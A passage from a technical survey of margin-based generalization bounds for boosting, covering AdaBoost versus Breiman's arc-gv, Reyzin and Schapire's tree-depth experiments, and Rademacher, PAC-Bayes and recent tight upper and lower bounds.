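Suppose the labels are coin tosses, half of them positive, so every classifier has a test error of one half. A one-point rule gives the same answer everywhere except at its own point. A vote over such rules therefore gives all inputs a common score, except at the rules' own points. The rules for a training point can change the score there by at most twice their share of the weight. If the common score is zero or positive, a negative example can have a margin above θ only if the rules for its point hold more than θ/2 of the total weight. The shares add up to at most 1, so fewer than 2/θ negative examples can have such a margin. If the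 common score is negative, the same limit applies to the positive examples.

At θ = 0.5, at most three examples of one label can therefore have margins above the threshold. Of a million training examples, at least 499,997 have margins at or below it, so the margin loss is about one half or more. The vote fits every training label, but the bound on its test error is at least 50%, as it should be. A lower threshold doesn't help, because at θ = 1/n the added terms are far above 1.

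AdaBoost would find such a vote, though slowly. Some vote has a margin of at least 1/n on every training example, so its average margin is at least 1/n under any weighting of the examples. That average equals the average of 2β over the base classifiers, weighted by their votes, so in every round some base classifier must have an advantage β of at least 1/(2n). By the training-error bound of the previous section, AdaBoost needs at most about 1.8 billion rounds to reach zero training error on 10,000 examples.

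Schapire and colleagues use this example to show that voting can add complexity, contrary to the common intuition that it only smooths its members' predictions. A single one-point rule that fit a large sample would deserve trust, because one such rule can label a sample in so few ways. A vote over many of these rules can produce every labeling, so its fit to the sample is no reason to trust it. How much complexity voting adds depends on the margin threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a small committee can approximate the vote, but at 1/n the committee would have to be larger than the sample.

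### Boosting and support vector machines

Support vector machines and AdaBoost both search for a linear classifier with large margins in a space that may have millions of dimensions. For AdaBoost, the coordinates of an input are the outputs of all the base classifiers in H. The table follows the comparisons by Schapire and colleagues and by Freund and Schapire.

| | Support vector machine | AdaBoost |
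|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | Euclidean norm | sum of absolute values |
| Size of the inputs | Euclidean norm, at most R | largest coordinate, which is 1 for votes |
| Goal | widest minimum margin | smallest sum of exp(−y f(x)), with f before normalization |
| Type of problem | quadratic program | approximately a linear program |
| Handling many dimensions | kernel | base learner picks one coordinate at a time |

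The choice of norm matters much more in a million dimensions than in a few. Freund and Schapire consider labels that a majority vote of a few base classifiers determines exactly. Suppose three classifiers out of a million determine the labels this way. Giving each of the three a weight of one third produces a vote margin θ of at least 1/3 on every input. Rescaling the weights to Euclidean length 1 gives a linear margin γ of at least 0.58, but the vector of a million ±1 answers has length R = 1,000, so R²/γ² is 3 million. The theorem for votes instead uses ln|H|/θ², which is about 124.

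On a particular sample, a support vector machine can find a wider margin by also using the irrelevant classifiers. But if the answers are random, 10,000 examples allow a margin of only about R/100. R²/γ² is then about 10,000, as large as the sample, so a Euclidean margin bound gives no guarantee.

The advantage reverses when the inputs are short. In the second section, a linear classifier could separate 100 points, each with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, under every labeling with a margin of 0.1. When the absolute weights sum to 1, the best margin on all 100 points is 0.01, so 1/θ² is 10,000 while R²/γ² is 100. Zhang (2019), in the lecture notes *CSC 665*, compares the two kinds of bound. Ignoring logarithms, each is proportional to the size of the weights times the size of the inputs, divided by the margin, and they differ only in the norms that measure those sizes. In N dimensions,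 using the wrong pair of norms can make the bound larger by a factor of √N. Margin theory thus favors boosting when a few base classifiers carry most of the information, and support vector machines when many coordinates contribute and each input is short.

The two norms also lead to different computations. If the base classifiers are already known, finding the vote with the widest minimum margin means solving

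maximize θ, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ θ for every training example, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the weights and θ, so this is a linear program. The support vector machine minimizes the squared length of w, which makes its problem quadratic and harder to solve.

Freund and Schapire consider how the methods search the many dimensions a more important difference. A kernel makes it unnecessary to compute the coordinates, whereas AdaBoost relies on its base learner to find useful ones. The reweighting steers the base learner to different coordinates in later rounds. Most of the practical work is in choosing a suitable kernel or base learner, and the resulting classifiers are usually very different.

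Support vector machines have a second guarantee, based on the number of support vectors, which is better than the margin bound when that number is small. Earlier work had suggested that boosting could also select a small set of informative examples, but Schapire and colleagues left open whether a bound of this type would be useful for boosting on real problems.

The goals in the table differ less as boosting proceeds. An example with vote margin m contributes exp(−Am) to AdaBoost's sum, where A is the total of the vote weights before normalization. An example with a margin of 0.1 counts about 1.5 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5 when A is 1, and about 3,000 times as much when A is 20, so the smallest margins come to dominate the sum. Still, AdaBoost never explicitly maximizes the minimum margin, and Freund and Schapire noted in 1999 that algorithms that did had been less successful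 in experiments.

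## Why did an algorithm with larger margins do worse than AdaBoost?

Leo Breiman designed an algorithm to enlarge margins, which AdaBoost does only as a by-product. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error. If large margins limit the test error, his algorithm should have done better.

### A bound from the smallest margin

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, began with a new theorem. It replaces the margin distribution with a single number, the minimum margin θ₀, which must be positive. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, state it for a finite set H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote satisfies

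test error ≤ b ( ln(2n) + ln(1/b) + 1 ) + ln(|H|/δ) / n, where b = 32 ln(2|H|) / (nθ₀²)

provided that b is at most 2n and θ₀ is above 4√(2/|H|). The bound shrinks roughly like 1/n, whereas the 1998 bound shrinks like 1/√n. The opening section showed the same gain for a classifier without training mistakes.

The next table compares the two bounds when every training margin is just above one half, H has a million members and δ = 0.01.

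| Examples | 1998 bound | Breiman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 2.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Breiman's bound has larger constants, so it is smaller than the 1998 bound only with about a million examples or more. But his argument rested on its faster rate. If the 1998 bound was a reason to think that the margin distribution governs the test error, then Breiman's bound was a stronger reason to think that the minimum margin does. The best algorithm would then be the one that maximizes the minimum margin.

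### How arc-gv works

Breiman treated learning as a game in which one player puts weights on the training examples and the other chooses a vote over the base classifiers. For each weighting, β is the largest advantage of any base classifier. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the smallest value of 2β over all weightings equals the largest minimum margin that any vote can achieve, written θ*.

In the example of ten points on a line, θ* is 1/3, the minimum margin when the three stumps have equal shares of the vote. No vote has a larger minimum margin, because the first player can put a third of the weight on each of the three groups of points that the stumps get wrong, and then every stump has a weighted error of at least 1/3.

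The 1998 theorem about AdaBoost guarantees margins only up to about β, which may be as little as half of θ*. Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv (for "arcing game value"), closes this gap. It follows AdaBoost in every step except the choice of the vote weight:

AdaBoost: α = ½ ln((1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β))

arc-gv: α = ½ ln((1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β)) − ½ ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))

Here m is the minimum margin of the vote so far. A base classifier with a weighted error of 0.3 has β = 0.2, and AdaBoost gives it a weight of 0.42 whatever m is. Arc-gv gives it 0.22 if m is 0.2, and 0.06 if m is 0.35. The arc-gv weight falls to zero as m approaches 2β. Breiman also kept the weights between 0 and 1. Without the upper limit, the second round would fail, because m is −1 after one imperfect base classifier and the formula then gives an infinite weight.

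The smaller vote weights also change how arc-gv reweights the examples. AdaBoost shifts weight onto the misclassified examples until the latest base classifier does no better than chance. Arc-gv stops when that classifier's weighted error reaches (1 − m)/2, where m is the minimum margin. For example, it stops at 0.4 when m is 0.2. The higher m is, the less the weights move from round to round.

If the base learner always finds the base classifier with the largest advantage, the minimum margin of arc-gv converges to θ*. For Breiman's original version, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006) proved in *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv* that the number of rounds that guarantees a minimum margin within ε of θ* grows like ε to the power −(3 − θ*)/(1 − θ*), which is 1/ε⁴ when θ* = 1/3.

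Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds on decision trees, which he pruned to a fixed number of leaves so that neither algorithm could use bigger trees than the other. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had higher margins across the whole distribution but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman concluded that neither the minimum margin nor the margin distribution determines the test error.

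### Linear programming

Grove and Schuurmans (1998) had reached a similar result by a different method, linear programming, in *Boosting in the Limit*. As the previous section showed, a linear program can find the vote with the widest minimum margin over known base classifiers. They used this to build boosting algorithms that achieve larger minimum margins than AdaBoost, but the new algorithms had worse test error more often than not. They concluded that "no simple version of the minimum-margin story can be complete".

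Their experiments are easier to reconcile with the 1998 theorem than Breiman's are. According to Rudin and colleagues, AdaBoost had smaller minimum margins in those experiments but larger margins overall. A linear program that maximizes the minimum margin will lower thousands of large margins if that raises the smallest one slightly. This can make the 1998 bound worse, because the bound depends on the margin loss at every threshold. Breiman's result was harder to explain because arc-gv seemed to have a better margin distribution as well as a larger minimum margin.

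### Does AdaBoost maximize the minimum margin?

If AdaBoost's minimum margin also converged to θ*, the comparison would make little sense, since both algorithms would have the same minimum margin in the long run. In several experiments AdaBoost did seem to approach θ*. Minimizing its objective, the sum of exp(−y f(x)), doesn't guarantee this, because multiplying the weights of any vote without training mistakes by a growing constant drives the sum to zero, however small the minimum margin is.

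Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, found the answer by following the example weights from round to round. In the ten-point example, the three groups of points end up with total weights of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.50. The best stump errs on the lightest group. The update raises that group to 0.50 and divides the other two by 1.62, so 0.50 becomes 0.31 and 0.31 becomes 0.19. The same three weights recur in a different order, and each group returns to its original weight after three rounds. The three stumps get equal vote weights in every cycle, so their shares of the total vote approach equality and the minimum margin converges to 1/3, the maximum.

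The same cycle can also keep AdaBoost from maximizing the minimum margin. Rudin and her co-authors constructed a sample of eight examples with eight base classifiers. Vote weights of 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, divided by 16, give every example a margin of 3/8. But AdaBoost, starting from equal example weights and always taking the best base classifier, can settle on only three of the eight. Exactly one of these three misclassifies each of seven examples, and all three classify the eighth correctly, so the example weights rotate as they do on the line. In each round one of the three has a weighted error of 0.19, and none of the other five base classifiers ever has a lower error. The minimum margin therefore converges to 1/3, which is less than 3/8.

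AdaBoost can fall further short of the maximum margin when the base learner doesn't find the best base classifier, which is common with decision trees. Rudin and colleagues showed this on a sample of four examples and five base classifiers. Always taking the best base classifier gives a minimum margin of 1/2, while taking others with 2β of at least θ* can give 1/3.

The limit on this shortfall comes from the condition, in the section on AdaBoost, under which the margin loss at θ shrinks to zero. Solving that condition for θ gives the threshold

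−ln(1 − 4β²) / ln((1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β))

The threshold is exactly 1/3 for 2β = 0.618, the value in the three-round cycle. Gunnar Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth had proved that the minimum margin eventually reaches at least this threshold, with θ* in place of 2β. In 2006, Rudin and colleagues proved that if 2β stays close to one value, the minimum margin converges close to the threshold for that value. They also proved that for any value between 0 and 1, there are samples where this happens. With a poor enough choice of base classifiers, AdaBoost can therefore end with a minimum margin of 0.26 when θ* is 0.5, or 0.10 when θ* is 0.2.

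If AdaBoost ends in a cycle, we can calculate its final margin exactly. In 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether it always does. Erik Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, proved with the help of language models that it doesn't. The counterexample has 2,500 examples with equal starting weights, eight base classifiers and θ* = 1/5. It contains two small learning problems, and AdaBoost works on one of them in each burst of five rounds. The fraction of bursts that go to one of the problems converges to an irrational number, which is impossible for a repeating sequence. The minimum margin may still converge, but a general explanation of when AdaBoost reaches θ* can't rely on cycles alone.

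In the 2006 work, Rudin and colleagues also studied the effect of margins without changing the algorithm. They drew 300 training examples with 800 random coordinates of ±1, labeled by a majority vote of the first 51. The base classifiers were the single coordinates and their opposites. They ran AdaBoost nine times for 3,000 rounds each, once choosing the best base classifier in every round and eight times choosing the one whose advantage was closest to a preset target. Higher targets gave larger minimum margins and lower error on 10,000 test examples, and the run with the best base classifiers had the lowest error. This supports the margin explanation, but the margin was not the only thing that varied, because a coordinate with a large advantage is also more likely to be one of the 51 that determine the label.

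### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated Breiman's experiment on five datasets: breast cancer, ionosphere (radar measurements), splice (DNA sequences) and two sets of handwritten digits, one of 1s and 7s and one of 4s and 9s. Like Breiman, they pruned the trees to 16 leaves. After 100 rounds they did not see the clear difference in margins that he had reported, so they ran 500. The table gives averages over ten random splits into training and test examples.

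| Dataset | Training / test examples | Test error, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 630 / 69 | 3.04% | 2.46% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9.71 | 7.86 |
| Ionosphere | 315 / 36 | 7.69% | 3.46% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 8.89 | 7.23 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 1.76% | 0.96% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 7.47 | 7.41 |
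| Digits 4 and 9 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 2.38% | 2.04% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 7.39 | 6.70 |
| Splice | 1,000 / 2,175 | 3.45% | 3.18% | 0.46 | 0.42 | 7.12 | 6.67 |

Breiman's finding held up. Arc-gv had larger minimum margins and higher test error than AdaBoost on all five datasets. The most striking difference in error was on ionosphere, but it amounts to about 2.8 mistakes for arc-gv and 1.2 for AdaBoost on only 36 test examples. The digit datasets are large enough for their results to be trusted.

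Reyzin and Schapire attribute the result to tree depth, shown in the depth columns. Both algorithms' trees had the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper, so some of their leaves depended on a longer chain of questions and applied to more specialized cases. The 1998 bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins. Larger margins need not lower the bound if they come from more complex trees, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

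They also measured overfitting in the individual trees. The gap between a single tree's test error and training error was wider for arc-gv on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The largest difference was on ionosphere, where the average gap was 9.9 points for arc-gv and 8.9 for AdaBoost.

A minimum margin near 1 requires trees that nearly memorize the sample. The average margin over the training examples equals 1 minus twice the trees' average training error, weighted by their votes, and it is at least as large as the minimum margin. A minimum margin of 0.97 therefore requires a weighted average error of at most 1.5%, whereas 0.77 allows up to 11.5%. On ionosphere, Reyzin and Schapire measured unweighted average errors of 2.6% for arc-gv and 10.9% for AdaBoost. Deeper trees can reach lower training error because they can fit a small sample more closely.

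Depth alone is a weak explanation, however. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees have almost the same average depth, 7.47 and 7.41, and the gaps of the individual trees are also close, at 2.0 and 1.9 points. Yet arc-gv makes 88 mistakes on 5,000 test images, compared with 48 for AdaBoost.

Depth also has very little effect on the bound. The digit images have 196 pixels with four brightness levels, so there are 588 possible questions. A tree with 16 leaves contains 15 questions, and if no leaf is more than seven questions deep, ln|H| is about 121. Removing the depth limit raises the number of possible tree shapes from 1.5 million to 9.7 million but adds only 1.8 to ln|H|, so the term that the 1998 bound adds to the margin loss grows by less than 1%. On the digits 4 and 9, arc-gv's larger minimum margin shrinks the same term by more than 7%, so the bound, taken literally, still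 favors arc-gv. Reyzin and Schapire's explanation needs a measure of complexity that is more sensitive to depth than the one in the theorem.

They also brought in depth after seeing Breiman's result. Breiman had controlled for the number of leaves, the usual measure of a tree's size. Lower test error for arc-gv would have counted as support for the margin theory, and when its test error was higher, the complexity term could be used to explain that too. Because the theory can accommodate either outcome, it predicts less than it first seemed to. However, Mason, Bartlett and Golea had already proposed depth as a measure of complexity in 2002, and the gaps of the individual trees support the same explanation without relying on the bound.

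### Stumps

Decision stumps remove the problem because they all have the same size and depth. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms with stumps for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| Dataset | Test error, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.15% | 4.29% | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
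| Ionosphere | 10.27% | 9.58% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.12% | 1.10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.38% | 6.28% | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Splice | 7.22% | 6.79% | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Arc-gv has the higher minimum margin on three of the five datasets, and Reyzin and Schapire report that its deficit on the other two disappears with more rounds. AdaBoost has the higher average margin on all five, by a factof two to four, and the lower test error on four. Once arc-gv could no longer build deeper trees, it raised the smallest margins at the expense of the rest, as the linear programs had done, and the 1998 theorem no longer predicts that it should have the lower test error.

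The results with stumps are only weak evidence against the minimum margin as the explanation. Where arc-gv has the larger minimum margin, both algorithms' minimum margins are negative, so Breiman's bound applies to neither vote. The results aren't strong evidence for the average margin either. The average margins differ by large factors, but the error rates differ by less than 0.7 percentage points, and on breast cancer the vote with an average margin of 0.07 had a slightly lower error rate than the one with 0.27. The 1998 bound also doesn't include the average margin.

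### Giving up a few examples

Wang and colleagues considered the reply incomplete for two reasons. First, Breiman's bound has a faster rate, so an explanation based on the margin distribution needs a bound based on that distribution that is at least as sharp. Second, it was unclear what makes one margin distribution better than another when their curves cross.

They proved a bound that deals with both points. Pick a threshold θ and let q be the margin loss at θ. Then the test error is at most p + ln|H|/n, where p is the number above q that satisfies

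q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ( (8/θ²) ln(2n²/ln|H|) ln|H| + ln|H| + ln(n/δ) ) / n

The left side is the relative entropy, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. The bound holds for every threshold above √(8/|H|), so we can choose the threshold that makes the bound smallest, which Wang and colleagues call the equilibrium margin. Using the minimum margin restricts the choice to q = 0, and they proved that their bound is always smaller than Breiman's.

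Suppose 100 of a million training examples have margins just above 0.05 and the rest have margins above 0.5. With a million base classifiers and δ = 0.01, Breiman's bound depends on the smallest margin, about 0.05, and comes to 3.2, which is vacuous. The new formula gives 68% at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it counts the 100 examples as errors, for a margin loss of 0.0001, and gives 1.2%. A few small margins therefore have little effect on the new bound, and an algorithm that raises them by lowering the others can make the bound worse.

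In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin than arc-gv and a lower test error when the complexity of the base classifiers was controlled. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou later proved a bound that covers both the 1998 bound and the minimum-margin bound, which removes Breiman's theoretical reason for singling out the smallest margin. But their bound doesn't give useful numbers for the disputed experiments. With 1,000 digit images, ln|H| = 121 and a threshold of 0.5, the right side of the equation is about 38, so the bound on the test error is 100%.

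The clearest test of the margin explanation would use base classifiers of equal complexity with which arc-gv has larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution. The theory predicts that arc-gv would then have lower test error, so a higher test error would be hard to reconcile with it. Reyzin and Schapire looked for such base classifiers, but AdaBoost had the higher average margin with every kind of constant-complexity classifier they tried. They suspected that arc-gv may need more complex base classifiers to raise the whole margin distribution.

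## How close have margin bounds come to the best possible?

The bounds in the dispute over arc-gv gave no useful numbers for the experiments at issue. A bound can be loose because of loose steps in its proof, which a better proof will fix, or because classifiers with the same margins differ that much in test error. To tell these cases apart, theorists needed sharper proofs and also lower bounds, which show that some classifier with large margins does badly on some distribution. By 2026 the upper and lower bounds agreed, up to constant factors, for hyperplanes and for most voting classifiers.

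### Matching random signs

The biggest simplification came from a new measure of richness. Toss a coin for each training input to give it a sign σ of +1 or −1, and see how well the best function in a class F matches the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over all coin tosses:

Rad(F) = average over σ of the largest value, for f in F, of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n

A single function scores 0, and a class that can produce every list of ±1 scores 1.

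For a finite set H of base classifiers, Rad(H) is at most √(2 ln|H| / n). The proof uses M, the largest of the |H| sums before the division by n. For any s > 0, exp(sM) is at most the total of exp(s × sum) over all |H| sums. Each coin toss contributes an average factor of (e^s + e^(−s))/2, which is at most exp(s²/2), so exp(sM) averages at most |H| exp(ns²/2). Taking logarithms shows that M averages at most ln|H|/s + ns/2. Setting s = √(2 ln|H| / n) and dividing by n gives the bound. With a million classifiers and 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.053, so on average the best classifier matches at most about 52.6% of the coin tosses.

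The votes over H, although infinite in number, have the same Rademacher complexity as H, because the sum for a vote is a weighted average of the sums for its base classifiers, and an average can't exceed its largest term. This holds even for the one-point rules, whose votes can match any signs, because those votes match each sign by a margin of only 1/n, and Rademacher complexity depends on the size of each margin as well as its sign.

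### A proof with a sloped loss

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, and Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, turned such measures into margin bounds. The error count jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes zero, so a tiny change in a vote can change it. The proof therefore uses a sloped loss, which is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at θ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Because this loss is at least the error and at most the margin loss at θ, it is enough to bound G, the largest gap over all votes between the expected sloped loss on a new example and the average sloped loss on the sample.

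Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of independent variables, G therefore exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. We can bound the average by comparing the sample with a second one and swapping paired examples by coin toss, as in Bartlett's proof. The coin tosses act as random signs, and the average of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the sloped losses.

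The contraction inequality of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand removes the loss. Passing every output through a function of slope at most 1/θ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/θ. To see why, hold all signs fixed except the first, and let A(f) be the rest of the sum for f. Averaging over the first sign gives half the largest value, over pairs f and g, of

loss of f on x₁ − loss of g on x₁ + A(f) + A(g)

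The two losses differ by at most |f(x₁) − g(x₁)|/θ. Because f and g can be swapped, we can drop the absolute value, which leaves the same average with the output divided by θ in place of the loss. Repeating this step for every example proves the inequality. The labels drop out because multiplying a fair ±1 coin toss by a fixed ±1 label doesn't change its distribution.

Together the steps give, for a threshold θ chosen in advance and every vote over H,

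test error ≤ margin loss at θ + (2/θ) √(2 ln|H| / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The logarithm of n in the 1998 theorem no longer appears. The next table compares the bounds when every training margin is just above one half, H has a million members and δ = 0.01.

| Examples | 1998 bound | Breiman's bound | Rademacher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 2.34 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
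| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The constants matter as much as the logarithm. Bartlett and Mendelson's definition of Rademacher complexity takes an absolute value, which adds a factor of two in the contraction step. Their bound is 0.45 for 10,000 examples, which is worse than the 1998 theorem gives. Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved a bound that holds for all thresholds θ at once, and showed that in general the power of 1/θ cannot be reduced.

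The same proof works for hyperplanes through the origin. Their Rademacher complexity is at most R/√n, by the random-walk calculation that bounded their fat-shattering dimension, so the main added term is 2R/(γ√n). For R = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, the added terms come to 0.5%, compared with 85% in Bartlett's first theorem. For the NIST digits, with R²/γ² of about 600 and 60,000 examples, they come to about 20%, while the luckiness bound was 136. That 20% is still a hundred times the error that Graepel and colleagues measured on the digit 0.

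### PAC-Bayes

John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor obtained small constants in 2002 with a different method, PAC-Bayes ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). It bounds the error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. The bound grows with the divergence of Q from a distribution P fixed beforehand. For hyperplanes through the origin, P can be the standard normal distribution over weight vectors, and Q the same distribution centered at μw, where w is the trained weight vector scaled to length 1. The divergence is then μ²/2. If inputs have length at most 1 and w classifies an example correctly with margin γ, a random draw from Q gets that example wrong no more often than a standard normal variable exceeds μγ. Suppose w has a margin of at least γ = 0.5 on each of 10,000 training examples, with δ = 0.05 and μ = 7. Q's training error is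 then at most about 0.0002. By the PAC-Bayes theorem, the relative entropy between Q's training error and its test error is at most (24.5 + ln(10,001/0.05))/10,000 = 0.0037, so Q's test error is at most 0.46%. Whenever w is wrong, a draw from Q is wrong at least half the time, so w's test error is at most 0.92%. The Rademacher bound in this case is 5.2%.

### Some small margins

Breiman's 1/n rate requires every example's margin to be at least the threshold, while the bounds that allow smaller margins shrink like 1/√n. David McAllester's 2003 PAC-Bayes bound was the first for hyperplanes to connect the two cases, but Larsen and Schalburg point out that it kept a term of order √(ln n / n) even when no margin is below the threshold.

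The connection comes from a more careful count of chance fluctuations. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, a classifier that is wrong half the time. If the error probability is p, the error on n examples fluctuates by only about √(p/n), and the inequalities of Chernoff and Bernstein take this into account. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou used this idea for votes in 2013. Write L for the margin loss at θ and

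K = (ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n

Their bound is

test error ≤ L + c (√(L·K) + K)

for some constant c. With L = 0 it has Breiman's rate, and with L near one half it has the rate of 1998. Suppose H has a million members, θ = ½, δ = 0.01, n is a million and c is 1. The added terms are then 0.0008 if no margin is below θ, 0.0035 if 1% are, and 0.015 if a quarter are. The 1998 theorem, also with constant 1, adds 0.028 in every case.

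Allan Grønlund, Lior Kamma and Kasper Green Larsen proved the counterpart for hyperplanes in 2020, with R²/γ² in place of ln|H|/θ². Hyperplanes have no voters from which to draw a committee, so the proof instead multiplies the inputs and the weight vector by a random matrix with k rows, which changes most scalar products very little, and then rounds the new weights to a grid. The grid has about exp(ck) points, regardless of the inputs' original dimension. Like the size of the committee, k must be about ln n divided by the squared margin.

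### Distributions that defeat large margins

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues showed in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) that no bound can be far better than those already known, by constructing cases where such a bound would fail.

If votes over H can achieve margin θ on k points under every labeling, then the best vote's average correlation with random labels is at least θ. That average is at most √(2 ln|H| / k), so k is at most 2 ln|H|/θ². Grønlund and colleagues built sets H for which k is within a constant factor of this limit. They drew the members of H at random and added the rule that always answers +1. To prove that a suitable vote exists, they ran a variant of AdaBoost on the random set.

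A lower bound comes from a distribution on about ln|H|/θ² points with random labels, where one point has nearly all the probability and each of the others has probability 1/(10n). Each rare point has a 90% chance of being absent from the sample, and if it is absent, an algorithm can only guess its label. The test error is therefore at least of order ln|H|/(θ²n), even though some vote has margin θ on every example.

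The lower bound gains a factor of ln n if it only has to show that some large-margin vote does badly, rather than that every algorithm does. In this construction every label is +1, and the probability is spread evenly over 2n/ln n points. For a million examples that makes about 145,000 points. The sample misses each one with probability 0.001, so about 145 are missing. A vote can answer −1 on up to about ln|H|/θ² of the missing points and +1 everywhere else, with margin θ throughout. Each missing point has probability ln n/(2n) instead of the earlier 1/(10n), which gives the extra ln n in the test error.

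The remaining term comes from noisy labels. Suppose the favored label of a point occurs with probability (1 + α)/2. An algorithm needs to see the point about 1/α² times to tell which label is favored. With 1,000 points, 100,000 examples and α = 0.03, it sees each point about 100 times but needs to see it about 1,000 times, so it picks the wrong label for many points. A vote that follows the favored labels has small margins only on the noisy examples.

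Grønlund and colleagues combined these ingredients. For every τ up to 0.49 there are a distribution and a set H for which, with probability at least 1/100, some vote has a margin loss of at most τ and

test error ≥ τ + c (√(τ · ln|H| / (θ²n)) + ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n))

This lower bound matches Gao and Zhou's upper bound except for a factor of √(ln n) in the middle term. Work in 2020 raised the lower bound by a factor of √(ln(1/τ)) and gave the same result for hyperplanes. With a million examples and a margin loss τ of 10%, the upper and lower bounds then differed by a factor of about two, ignoring constants.

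### Closing the gap

Larsen and Schalburg removed the difference for hyperplanes in February 2025. In November Larsen and Schalburg did the same for votes over a finite H. The result for votes is

test error ≤ L + c ( √( L (ln(e/L) · ln|H| / θ² + ln(e/δ)) / n ) + (ln(θ²n/ln|H|) · ln|H| / θ² + ln(e/δ)) / n )

It holds for all votes and for all thresholds above √(e ln|H| / n). For hyperplanes, R²/γ² takes the place of ln|H|/θ².

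The 1998 proof drops two groups of examples, and so needs a committee of about ln n/θ² members. Larsen and Schalburg improve on it by keeping both groups and subtracting one from the other. A committee that often misjudges the vote on new examples does so about equally often on training examples, so most of the resulting error cancels.

They make this precise by noting that the committee's chance of a margin above θ/2 on an example depends only on the vote's own margin there. The difference between new and training examples is then a gap between the expected and the average value of one function of the margin, which is the problem that the sloped loss already solved. The function has a jump at zero, so Larsen and Schalburg replace it with a continuous one that slopes down to 0 between 0 and θ. Its steepness is at most about exp(−ckθ²)/θ, and contraction bounds the gap by roughly

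exp(−ckθ²) √(ln|H| / (θ²n))

The square-root term is already as small as the target, so the exponential term only has to match the margin loss L. A committee of about ln(e/L)/θ² members is enough for that. For L = 10%, the factor ln(e/L) is 3.3 at any sample size, while the factor it replaces is 13.8 at a million examples.

When H is infinite but has VC dimension d, the Rademacher bound still works, since Rad(H) is at most a constant times √(d/n). The bounds that improve when few margins are small were harder to sharpen. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, proved one of Gao and Zhou's form with

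K = ( (d/θ²) · ln x · ln²(ln x) + ln(1/δ) ) / n, where x = θ²n/d

The lower bound includes ln x but not ln²(ln x), which is about 3.7 for x = 1,000 and 6.9 for x = 1,000,000. The extra factor comes from a bound on covering numbers by Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin, which has an adjustable number ε. In that bound, the logarithm of the covering number grows like a logarithm raised to the power 1 + ε, but the fat-shattering dimension must be taken at a scale ε times finer, which multiplies it by 1/ε². Høgsgaard and Larsen set ε = 1/ln(ln x), so the extra power adds only a constant factor and 1/ε² becomes ln²(ln x). *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the power can be exactly 1 at large enough scales, but its constants may depend on the scale, so this result alone does not remove the factor.

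Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, removed it for votes whose training margins all exceed θ. The proof is short, and its idea came out of exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. It changes the second sample to only m = εn/2 new examples. If a vote has margins above θ on all n training examples but a test error of at least ε, it gets every new example wrong with probability at least ε^m.

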